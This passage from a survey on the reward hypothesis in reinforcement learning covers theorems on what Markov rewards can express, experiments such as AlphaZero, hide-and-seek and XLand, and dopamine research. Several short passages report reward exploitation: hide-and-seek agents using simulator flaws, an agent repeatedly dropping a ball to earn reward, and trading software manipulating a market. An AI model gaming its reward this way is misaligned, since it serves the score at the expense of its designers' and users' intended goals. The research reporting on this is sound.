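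Goals with an absolute priority violate continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers a goal that puts safety first, so that any extra chance of a disaster, however small, outweighs any other gain. Under this goal, no gamble between a wonderful trip and a fatal crash can be exactly as good as an ordinary trip. A 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner shows that without continuity, an outcome's utility becomes a list of numbers. The list with the higher first entry is better, and the second entry matters only if the first is tied. For the safety-first goal, Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough, one for the chance of avoiding disaster and one for everything else.

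They concede that such goals may be uncommon. A car with this goal would never leave the garage if driving were even slightly riskier than staying there. In a known environment, a large penalty for crashing can also rank policies the same way. If the crash risks of any two policies are either equal or at least 0.001 apart, and the rest of the reward varies by at most 100, any penalty above 100,000 is large enough.

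Goals that cannot be compared violate completeness. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's argument that some values, perhaps happiness and justice, have no common measure. A stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it cannot be "greater" overall. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who finds two jobs equally good should take whichever adds a small bonus, while someone who cannot compare them may still be unable to choose. Reward cannot express this difference, because any two totals are either equal or one is larger.

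A designer who writes a reward has to judge in advance, for every case, whether happiness or justice is better. An agent has to choose between them anyway when it acts, but its choice need not reflect a judgement that one is better. Abel and colleagues recommend that designers know what they give up when they write a reward and stay open to other ways of stating goals, but they don't want to abandon the hypothesis.

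### Two rooms and two buttons

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues start from behaviour instead of preferences over histories. They fix an environment and define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each kind of task, they prove that there are some that no Markov reward can express.

Their main example is a task in which the agent must act differently in two states. A player enters a red room and then a blue room, and presses button 1 or button 2 in each. The designer wants the player to press a different button in each room and doesn't mind which comes first. Let the rewards for buttons 1 and 2 be $a_1$ and $a_2$ in the red room, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ in the blue room.

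| Red room | Blue room | Total reward | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button 1 | Button 2 | $a_1 + b_2$ | Yes |
| Button 2 | Button 1 | $a_2 + b_1$ | Yes |
| Button 1 | Button 1 | $a_1 + b_1$ | No |
| Button 2 | Button 2 | $a_2 + b_2$ | No |

The two wanted totals add up to $a_1 + a_2 + b_1 + b_2$, and so do the two unwanted ones. Suppose both wanted policies are optimal, each with a total of $V$. Then the unwanted totals also add up to $2V$. Neither can be more than $V$, so both equal $V$. Any Markov reward that makes both wanted policies optimal therefore makes the unwanted ones optimal too. Discounting doesn't change this, since it only multiplies the blue rewards by a constant.

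The task violates Bowling and colleagues' axiom about time. Under the axiom, an earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures but never reverse which one is better. In this task, which button is better in the blue room depends on what the player did in the red room.

This problem arises only when the designer cares how several policies compare. If just one of the wanted policies would do, a reward of 1 for button 1 in the red room and 1 for button 2 in the blue room is enough. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same state.

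To see how often a task cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward that made exactly those policies optimal. The share of sets with such a reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to what people want from machines, but they show that the two-button task is not an isolated case.

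A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights depend on how often the policy takes each action in each state. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in the rewards. A designer can use linear programming, a standard method, to find rewards that satisfy a list of such inequalities or show that none exist. Abel and colleagues prove that this takes a reasonable amount of computation, but the designer must already know the environment and which policies are acceptable.

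### Several goals at once

Silver and colleagues wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply that maximising a weighted combination cannot produce some good compromises between objectives. They argue for vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective.

Suppose a robot can bring a stranded family 10 units of food and no water, 10 units of water and no food, or 4 units of each. The family needs both, and the amounts of food and water are the robot's scores on two goals. With a weight of $w$ on food and $1-w$ on water, the options are worth $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two is always worth at least 5, so maximising a weighted sum never selects the balanced load. Maximising the lower of the two scores does, because the lower scores are 0, 0 and 4.

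The robot's best choice depends on whether the rule takes the worse score before or after averaging over chance. If the rule averages each goal first, the robot can toss a coin between the two unbalanced loads. This gives an average of 5 units of food and 5 of water, which beats 4 of each, although the family lacks either food or water on any given day. To avoid this, the rule has to take the worse score in each outcome and then average, which gives the coin toss a score of 0 and the balanced load a score of 4.

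Skalse and Abate prove a general result about goals that, like the coin-tossing version, depend on the average return for each objective. They require a Markov reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to make the right one optimal, because training seldom finds the best policy and so depends on how the reward ranks mediocre ones. A single reward can do this only if the goal is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Apart from trivial cases, it therefore cannot express the goals of maximising the worst average return, pursuing objectives in strict order of priority, meeting as many targets as possible, or maximising one objective while keeping another above a minimum. The theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining individuals' preferences into those of a group.

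This limits what adding up rewards can express, but it is a weaker objection to using a single number. When each outcome gets its own score, the numbers 0, 0 and 4 express the family's need exactly. An agent with a vector reward also needs a rule for choosing between vectors. If its choices satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, a single utility function represents them.

The better argument for vectors is that they help an agent adapt faster when circumstances change. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent that tracks food and water separately can adjust almost at once when the family finds a well, while one that has only seen a combined score has to learn again from new rewards. Silver and Sutton's later proposal, in which a network combines many measurements to suit the user, keeps some of this flexibility.

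Vamplew and colleagues also assess the abilities on Silver and colleagues' list. They accept that a single reward is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation, and even for agents to develop and use a language. They doubt that it is enough for the full complexity of human language, in which a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust. They argue that perception, social intelligence and adapting to new tasks also involve trade-offs. But a task can involve trade-offs without needing a vector reward. If losing trust reduces the speaker's later rewards, an agent that maximises one total already has a reason to protect that trust. Vamplew and colleagues grant that such an agent could develop several internal goals, as animals did under evolution, but they think it more practical to design them in.

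They also claim that a single reward is riskier, even if it produces intelligence. They compare the pebble collector of the 2021 paper to the AI in the paperclip story. They also give a more ordinary example of software that trades a household's solar power and learns to manipulate the market because that raises its one score. With separate scores for safety, cost and comfort, the people in charge could see which trade-off the system made, change it, and have the system stop and ask when it meets an unfamiliar trade-off.

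Separate scores would make a system easier to inspect and correct, but they would not make it safe by themselves. A list of scores that omits market manipulation has the same gap as a single reward that omits it, and a designer who thinks of the problem can add a penalty to either. Vamplew and colleagues offer no experiment comparing the two approaches, and they admit that separate scores would not guarantee control of a system more intelligent than people.

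### Risk, and what an agent could have done

A risk-averse person might prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists represent this preference with a utility that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root of the total. A Markov reward cannot generally reproduce such a utility. With the square root, one coin is worth 1 and two are worth about 1.41, so the second coin must earn only about 0.41. But a Markov reward has to be the same for both coins if the agent picks them up in the same state and in the same way.

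Skalse and Abate prove that, for every discount factor of at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable paths in the same order have returns that differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. Neither return can therefore be a nonlinear function of the other. The exception is a tree-shaped environment, where only one route leads to each state. The state then shows how much reward the agent has already collected, so a new reward can make the return any nonlinear function of that total.

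They also describe modal tasks, such as "always be able to return to the start", which depend on what an agent could do as well as on what it does. For any known environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and penalise the rest. No single ordinary reward does this in every environment, because the same state may have a way back in one environment but not in another. Such goals would be useful for a robot that trains in a simulation and then works in a real building, where a door may lock behind it.

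### Adding memory, or scoring the whole outcome

A common reply to these results is that the state can include the relevant history. If a light in the blue room shows which button the player pressed in the red room, a reward of 1 for pressing the other button and 0 otherwise expresses the two-button task. Adding history to the state solves any problem caused only by the restriction to Markov rewards.

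Including the full history in the state greatly increases the number of states. A player who presses one of two buttons 20 times can produce more than a million sequences, and a learner that treats each as a separate state will hardly ever see the same one twice. Often a summary of the history is enough. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a "stock" to the state, which without discounting is a running total of past rewards. This lets an agent pursue many goals that depend on the total in a nonlinear way. In the video game Pong, they trained one agent to finish with any score they specified within a range, instead of always trying for the highest.

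For the stranded family, the state would need running totals of food and water. The robot could then earn a reward whenever the smaller total rises. With 4 units of food and 3 of water on board, another unit of water would earn 1 and another unit of food would earn nothing. If each total can be any whole number from 0 to 10, every original state becomes 121 states. The method also requires knowing which parts of the history to summarise, and for some goals that may be most of it.

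Another reply is that the designer can wait until the end and score the whole outcome with any function, such as the smaller of the two totals. The designer then needs no rule for rewarding each step. But the robot gets no reward until it has finished, which makes credit assignment harder. It may also need to see its running totals to act well.

Goals for language models are unusually easy to express as a single reward. The model's state already includes the history, so a score for a finished answer counts as a Markov reward. Such a reward can therefore, in principle, express a rule such as "use a different method in each half of the proof". The remaining problem is that the reward comes only after the answer is finished.

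Neither reply shows how a single reward could express a goal that breaks the original four axioms. A limit on average emissions, an absolute priority or a pair of incomparable values needs something other than a single expected total. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 ways of stating goals, including logical formulas and several kinds of reward. It found none that could express nearly everything and was also straightforward to optimise with existing methods.

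### Why expression does not settle ability or learning

These theorems count against the reward hypothesis as a claim about all goals. They count much less against the reward-is-enough hypothesis, because an agent can develop an ability while pursuing a goal that only roughly matches what its designer wanted. A robot that maximises the weighted sum of food and water may bring the family the wrong load, but it still has to find supplies, recognise them and carry them back. Abel and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether rewards can induce "the right kinds of attributes of cognition, not just behavior".

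A goal may be impossible to learn in practice even if a reward can express it perfectly. A reward for valid proofs matches the goal exactly, but a system that never produces a valid proof learns nothing from it.

Two rewards can express the same goal but differ greatly in how easy they are to learn from. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, tries to beat the previous day's time. If the runner is rewarded for improving but not penalised for getting slower, the best plan is to slow down and speed up again for ever. Adding a matching penalty for getting slower removes this loophole and leaves the best plan for the marathon unchanged, while the runner gets feedback every day instead of only at the finish line.

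## Experiments with agents trained from scratch in games and simulations

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI ran several experiments that come close to directly testing whether a simple reward in a rich world produces complex behaviour. An agent trained from scratch starts with random parameters and has no human examples to copy, so its behaviour must come from its reward, its world and anything else its designers built in. Those additions often determined whether the agent learned anything.

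### A reward only for the result

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained separate copies of a program called AlphaZero to play chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The only reward was the result of each game, with a draw counting as 0. The chess copy played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, on about 5,000 specialised chips. After four hours it overtook Stockfish, the program that won a leading computer chess championship in 2016. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained copy won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also learned the 12 openings that people play most often, without training on human games.

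AlphaZero does not use the plain policy gradient. Before each move it runs a search, which explores 800 continuations and favours moves that its network rates highly. The search produces a set of move probabilities, $\pi$, which is usually a better guide than the network's first guess, $p$. The network also predicts the result of the game, $v$, and the program later compares this with the actual result, $z$. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce

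$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is small when the network predicts results well, and the second is small when its first guess agrees with the search. The third keeps the parameters from growing too large.

AlphaZero's search does much of the credit assignment. The reward arrives only once per game, but the search compares alternative moves at each position, which gives the network a training target each time. This works only because AlphaZero has the exact rules and can compute the board after any sequence of moves. The designers also matched the network's structure to the board's grid and scaled the random noise in AlphaZero's play to the usual number of legal moves.

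Self-play also helps because it gives an agent an opponent of equal skill at every stage of learning, so the results provide some information about how well it played. A beginner who only played grandmasters would lose every game and couldn't tell from the results which attempts were better.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that generality and strength can be combined. Only the method is general, since each trained copy plays just one game.

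### Running and jumping for a reward for speed

A board game comes with an obvious reward, but walking does not. Researchers had usually tuned a reward by hand for each kind of movement or started from recordings of people. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, rewarded simulated bodies mainly for moving forward and put the variety into the terrain. Their simplest body, a two-legged walker that cannot move sideways, received this reward at each step:

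$$r = 10v_x + 0.5n_z - |\Delta_h - 1.2| - 10\,I[\Delta_h < 0.3] - 0.1\lVert u\rVert^2$$

Here $v_x$ is forward speed, $n_z$ measures how upright the torso is, from −1 to 1, and $\Delta_h$ is the height of the torso above the feet. $I$ is 1 if that height is below 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and $u$ is the effort in the joints. A walker moving at one metre per second earned 10 for its speed, so speed usually added more to the reward than posture did.

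The software generated a new course for every episode, with hurdles, gaps, hills or platforms. The walker learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as its own body and to crouch under platforms, although neither was rewarded directly. Crouching even carried a small penalty of 0.4 per step for lowering the torso from 1.2 to 0.8, but a walker stuck in front of a platform got no reward for speed. A four-legged body learned to steer around walls and to distinguish obstacles it had to climb from those it could walk around.

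Walkers also improved faster on courses where the hurdles grew gradually taller than on courses that mixed tall and low hurdles at random. A walker has to clear a hurdle by luck before the reward can reinforce the jump, and it would almost never clear a very tall one that way.

Results were weaker for the humanoid, which has 21 powered joints. Its gaits varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting point, and Heess and colleagues call some of them "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory". They found that results depended on the algorithm, the details of the reward and the rule for ending an episode after a fall. They also gave every body measurements of the ground ahead and a network already divided into one part for the body and one for the terrain. They claim only that varied terrain makes good behaviour more likely and easier to learn, not that it is sufficient.

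### Opponents as a source of new problems

Unlike a fixed hurdle, an opponent that is also learning gets harder to beat. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI built a game of hide-and-seek with one to three agents on each side, movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. At each step the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither side earned anything during the hiders' head start. The only other reward was a penalty of 10 for straying too far from the play area.

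No agent earned anything for touching a box or a ramp, but the two teams went through six strategies.

| Episodes played | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Push boxes together into a shelter and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to jump into the shelter |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
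| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building the shelter |

Agents had to keep changing their behaviour to earn the same reward. Chasing was enough for the seekers until the hiders learned to build a shelter. The agents therefore created a series of new problems for each other that nobody had to design. The variety of the world also contributed to the range of behaviour. When Baker and colleagues made the layout less random, fewer strategies appeared, and hiders sometimes just carried a box around as a shield.

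The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Riding a box works only because the simulation lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground. Some hiders used another flaw to leave the play area, hidden behind a wall of boxes. The reward is based on being out of sight, so hiders can earn it either by building a clever shelter or by exploiting a programming oversight.

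Baker and colleagues also tested whether the agents could use their skills on other tasks. They gave agents that had played millions of rounds of hide-and-seek five new tasks with the same boxes and controls, and compared them with agents that started from random parameters. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks, including one in which an agent had to lock a box and return to where it started. They were slightly slower to learn another task, in which the agent had to build a shelter around a post.

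That result illustrates a version of Simon's point about the ant. The test suggests that the hiders had learned to build shelters in one situation, in a form that further training could not easily reuse, even though anyone watching one build a fort would say that it knows how to build shelters. Baker and colleagues think the improvements on the other tasks came from how the network represented objects rather than from any reusable skill.

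The setup also helped the agents by giving them the positions and speeds of objects in view instead of images, and by letting them grab or lock an object with a single action. During training, the network that estimated future reward had access to the whole scene, including what the agents could not see. Runs with a quarter or less of the usual amount of experience per update never got as far as locking the ramps away.

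### Worlds that adjust to the learner

DeepMind's XLand varied the goal as well as the world. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) generated three-dimensional worlds with ramps, coloured objects and up to three players. Each player received a goal such as "hold the purple sphere" or "see the opponent", sometimes with several conditions combined, and earned a reward of 1 for every step on which the goal was satisfied. A game lasted 900 steps, or two minutes of simulated time. The agent trained on about 700,000 different games in total.

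The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve, though this required only one successful step out of 900. It often did much better. On 42 tasks that the researchers wrote by hand, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag, it averaged 585 out of a possible 900 without having trained on any of them. In one of these tasks, it had to keep a ball off the floor at the bottom of a slope without holding it. An earlier version repeatedly lifted and dropped the ball, earning reward while it fell. The final version threw the ball up the slope and often managed to pin it against a wall with its body.

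Stooke and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on the conjecture that trial and error in a rich world will produce intelligence. They removed parts of the training method, which in full had ordinary rewards and two aids for agents that were just starting to learn.

One aid to training was software that chose the tasks. It had the agent attempt each candidate task ten times and compared the agent's scores with those of a player making random moves. It kept tasks on which the agent clearly beat the random player but did not yet do well.

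The other aid, self reward-play, got the agent to move. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that has satisfied its goal does best to stand still, because any change might end the reward. Under self reward-play, the goal reverses each time the agent achieves it. After picking up the sphere, the agent earns its next reward for putting it down, so it learns both to make a change and to undo it.

With these aids, a new agent could earn some reward in 84% of test tasks after 16 billion steps, but without them it learned no meaningful behaviour. The worlds were just as varied and the rewards just as plentiful in principle, but most tasks were too hard or too easy to teach a beginner anything. A rich world was not enough by itself, so XLand also needed software to find tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. In hide-and-seek, opponents provide such tasks automatically.

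XLand's designers also gave the network a special structure for goals with several options and trained it to predict which conditions currently held. Later generations of agents began by imitating the best agent of the previous generation, so training involved a good deal of imitation, though none of it was of people.

### What a reward at every step is worth

A lock with 20 two-way choices shows why these aids make such a difference. It has $2^{20}$ settings, or 1,048,576. If the only reward comes when all 20 choices are right, trying every setting in turn may take more than a million attempts. If each right choice brings an immediate reward, each position needs at most two tries, so 40 are always enough. A reward after every fifth choice is nearly as good, because each group of five has 32 settings and the four groups take at most 128 short attempts.

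All three rewards favour the same setting of the lock and differ only in how long it takes to find.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions per player, and much of the map is hidden. OpenAI Five defeated the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although opponents abandoned many of those games early.

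The goal was to win, but the reward covered 21 kinds of event. Each player received a reward of 5 for winning, 6 for destroying an enemy barracks and 0.006 for each unit of gold. Players lost 1 for dying and 0.15 for each second spent in the wrong part of the map. Killing an enemy hero had a reward of −0.6 because the gold and experience from a kill already added so much reward that the designers wanted to reduce the total.

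The five players raised another credit assignment problem, because a player might earn reward for something a teammate did. Berner and colleagues dealt with this through a setting called team spirit, $\tau$:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

Here $\rho_i$ is player $i$'s own reward and $\bar\rho$ is the team's average. If one player earns 1 and the others nothing, a team spirit of 0.5 gives that player 0.6 and each teammate 0.1. A low setting early in training gave the players clearer feedback on their own skills. The eventual aim was a setting of 1, where all five players share all rewards equally.

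OpenAI Five, which trained for 180 days over ten months, also had fixed rules for buying items and choosing which abilities to improve, and it played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. So although its success is good evidence that reinforcement learning can master a very complex game, it only weakly supports the claim that a simple reward is enough.

A smaller experiment in the same work is more relevant, because Berner and colleagues trained a version with a reward only for winning or losing. They also had to discount future rewards more slowly. In the comparison run with the detailed reward, the weight given to future rewards faded over about three minutes, so at the start of a 45-minute game a win counted for less than a millionth of its value. In the win-only run the weight faded over about an hour, so the win counted for almost half. To the researchers' surprise, this version learned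 to beat a hand-written program consistently. It needed much more experience than the version with the detailed reward, and it played the opening less well than the later fights. A simple reward could therefore teach a good deal of Dota 2, but nobody has shown that it could have produced a champion with a practical amount of training.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned to imitate recorded human games, then improved by playing against a league of other versions of itself. Imitation gave it a policy that already built armies and attacked, so it could use wins and losses to refine a sensible way of playing. It reached grandmaster level in 2019.

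### When the first reward is too far away

Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s Atari game, became the standard example of a reward too rare to find by chance. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists what the player must do to earn the first points: climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy, and climb a third ladder to reach a key. All of this takes place in the first of 24 rooms. DeepMind's DQN, which had learned many other Atari games from the screen and the score, scored 0 after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play. It explored by occasionally pressing a random button, and random presses almost never produce the whole sequence.

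A common remedy is a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In one simple form the agent receives

$$r^+ = r + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where $r$ is the reward from the game, $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has been in situation $s$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The first visit earns $\beta$ and the hundredth earns a tenth of that. The agent now has a reason to go down the ladder long before it finds the key.

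*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and Lehman, 2019) describes a program that records the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. The original version could return by loading a saved state of the game. Once it had found routes with high scores, it trained a network to imitate them. It scored over 43,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, almost four times the previous best. With some human knowledge about what to keep track of, such as which room the player is in, it averaged over 650,000. In Pitfall, another Atari game with very rare rewards, the version with human knowledge was the first algorithm to score above zero.

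Remembering the furthest point reached and returning to it helps an agent find a distant reward if the agent can recognise progress. Suppose an agent must get through 20 doors in a row, with two options at each. The right choice opens the door to a new room, the wrong one ends the attempt, and only the last room gives a reward. An agent choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. An agent that remembers the furthest room and can return to it needs at most two tries per door, or 40 in all, even with no reward along the way. But if the rooms all look alike, the agent cannot tell that it has made progress, and its memory doesn't help. Exploration methods replace the missing rewards with an assumption that new-looking situations are worth reaching.

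Rewarding agents for novelty often requires a person to judge which kinds of novelty matter. In the hide-and-seek world, Baker and colleagues trained agents on curiosity bonuses alone. When the bonus counted only the positions of the boxes, the agents moved them around a lot. When it counted everything the agents could observe, including speeds and angles, they moved the boxes far less, because almost any small motion now counted as new. A more elaborate curiosity method did only slightly better. The researchers had to choose which kinds of novelty to reward, which they had not needed to do when teams competed.

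### Learning the world, and learning how to learn

Two later DeepMind projects reduced how much designers had to supply. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents Dreamer, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data or a sequence of easier tasks. Earlier systems had needed one or both. The task does give a reward at each of twelve steps along the way, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe, rather than only at the end.

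Dreamer learns to predict what it will observe and what reward it will receive after each action. It then trains its policy on imagined sequences of 16 steps, and a separate network estimates the rewards beyond them. Most of Dreamer's knowledge of how a world works therefore comes from prediction rather than reward, which fits the view in the 2021 paper. Hafner and colleagues used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots.

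People usually design the learning rule too. Researchers spent years refining the policy gradient, for instance, through theory and experiment. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues had a computer discover such a rule. Two of them, David Silver and Satinder Singh, also co-wrote the 2021 paper that proposed the hypothesis.

The method involves learning at two levels. Many agents play different games, and one shared network, the meta-network, determines how each agent updates its policy. The meta-network starts with random parameters, so the first updates are useless. The system repeatedly adjusts the meta-network so that agents trained with it would get more reward. The agents also make extra predictions with no preset meaning, which the meta-network can use in any way that helps. In the final learned rule, some of these predictions anticipated large rewards and changes in how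 random the policy would be.

Oh and colleagues discovered one rule using 57 Atari games, and it also worked well in unfamiliar sets of games with quite different images and controls. A second rule, discovered using 103 environments, performed better. More varied environments improved the rule, much as they had improved the behaviour of individual agents.

This is some of the best evidence for the 2021 conjecture, because a process driven only by reward produced a learning rule, which experts normally design. It also narrows Roitblat's objection that designers always supply the method, although the researchers still provided the two-level procedure, the form of the networks and all the games. Discovering a rule also uses far more experience than training one agent with a known rule, because hundreds of agents must learn in parallel.

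### The need for cheap, exact simulators

Every agent described here learned in software that could run faster than real time or in many copies at once. A person playing one game an hour without a break would need about 5,000 years to play the 44 million games in AlphaZero's chess training. The 16 billion steps of the XLand experiment, which were only the beginning of training, amount to 68 years of play. One agent could get through them in about four days.

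Simulators also make failure harmless. A simulated walker can fall a million times without being damaged, and Go-Explore can reload the game from just before a fatal jump. Simulators can also score every attempt instantly and without error, which a robot in a real kitchen cannot rely on. Dreamer partly reduces the need for outside experience by practising in its own predictions, but it still needs outside experience to learn to make them. In Minecraft, it could get that experience from a copy of the game that ran for as long as necessary.

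None of these agents acquired human language, which their worlds didn't require. Programmers can simulate chess exactly and the physics of boxes and ramps fairly well, but nobody can simulate a person exactly. Agents could develop a language by talking to one another, as Ineffable Intelligence may intend in its simulated worlds, but that language need not resemble any that people speak.

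## Evidence from animal brains and evolution

Silver and colleagues meant their hypothesis to explain natural as well as artificial intelligence. It is harder to test in animals than in programs, because researchers did not choose an animal's reward and cannot start the animal from random parameters. But neuroscientists can record from an animal's brain while it learns, and in the 1990s some found cells whose activity closely matched a quantity from reinforcement learning.

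### Dopamine and errors in predicting reward

Certain neurons in the midbrain release a chemical called dopamine in many parts of the brain. Rats with an electrode in these neurons' pathways will press a bar to stimulate the pathways, often in preference to food or sex. Animals on drugs that block dopamine's effects are slower to learn to press a bar for food.

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its normal rate when the juice was due.

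The neurons therefore seemed to signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Temporal-difference learning uses the same quantity:

$$\delta(t) = r(t) + \gamma V(t+1) - V(t)$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward at time $t$ and $V(t)$ is the value. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). An untrained monkey expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of +1. Once the monkey has learned that juice follows the light, $V$ jumps from 0 to 1 when the light comes on, which produces an error of +1. When the juice arrives, the reward of 1 cancels the fall in $V$ from 1 to 0, so the error is 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, $V$ still falls, so the error is −1.

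In the algorithm, the signal moves back from the juice to the light in stages. Suppose a pause separates the two and each update moves a prediction halfway to its target. After one trial, the pause has a value of 0.5 and the light still has a value of 0. On the second trial, reaching the pause is better than expected, so the light's value rises to 0.25.

The match impressed many neuroscientists because Sutton and Barto had developed the algorithm years earlier, for machines as well as animals. Data on animal learning had inspired them, so the match was not a complete coincidence. The neurons also responded in much the same way to apple as to juice, and Schultz and colleagues proposed that they combine signals from many brain regions into a single number and broadcast it widely. This number is close to the scalar reward of the 2021 hypothesis.

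Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food and researchers then add a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the food is no surprise. Psychologists call this blocking. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons in this situation, and the rats did learn about the added cue.

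This is strong evidence that brains learn from something like a reward signal. It is much weaker evidence about where most abilities come from. The monkeys learned when to reach for a lever, but they could already see the light and control their arms.

### The dispute over what dopamine signals

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed a different account. They think that when an animal gets a reward, its brain looks back to see what came before it. From how often a cue precedes a reward, the brain can work out how often a reward follows the cue:

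$$p(\text{reward} \mid \text{cue}) = p(\text{cue} \mid \text{reward})\,\frac{p(\text{reward})}{p(\text{cue})}$$

If an animal has had 10 rewards, 8 of them after a tone, and has heard the tone 20 times, the chance of a reward after the tone is 0.8 × 10/20, or 0.4. On this account, dopamine signals that an event is worth explaining because it is a reward or seems to cause one.

The two accounts usually predict similar dopamine signals, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests where their predictions differ. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice, the region with the strongest evidence for prediction errors. In the simplest test, mice that had never tasted sucrose received drops of it at random moments, every 12 seconds on average. If dopamine signals prediction error, the response should have shrunk slightly as the mice came to expect sucrose in that place. But it grew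 in every mouse, although the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop.

In another test, one cue led to a second cue and then to sucrose. The researchers suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the reward, which should have prevented learning according to the standard model. Every mouse still learned. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the standard model might still fit their data under other assumptions about which situations the animal treats as different, which nobody can observe directly.

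Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, defended the prediction-error account along these lines. They trained mice to associate a cue with a reward, then added extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less after the original cue and their dopamine response to it fell. When a different cue announced the extra rewards, neither changed. Qian and colleagues found that this conflicted with Jeong's model but fitted temporal-difference learning, provided the learner represented the time between trials in a suitable way. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (January 2026) replies that the mice may have treated the two cues as partly equivalent. Every reward would then still have followed a cue of the same general kind, protecting the original association.

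A month later, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reported a result that is harder for the standard account to explain. One group of mice heard a tone followed by sucrose about once a minute, and another group received the same pairing about once every ten minutes. The first group needed 94 pairings to learn and the second only 8.8, so both took about the same total time. In the first group, nine out of ten pairings had apparently made no difference. The temporal-difference models that Burke and colleagues tested did not reproduce this, but Jeong's model did, because it gives each reward more weight when rewards are rarer. With an hour between rewards, however, mice needed 3.6 pairings, rather than the 1.3 expected if the number fell in strict proportion to the time between rewards.

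Some defenders have also changed their account. In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026), Hennig, Burrell and two colleagues, who all worked on the 2025 defence, propose that a burst of dopamine both teaches an animal to respond to a cue and directly prompts the response. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the temporal-difference account significantly or to abandon it.

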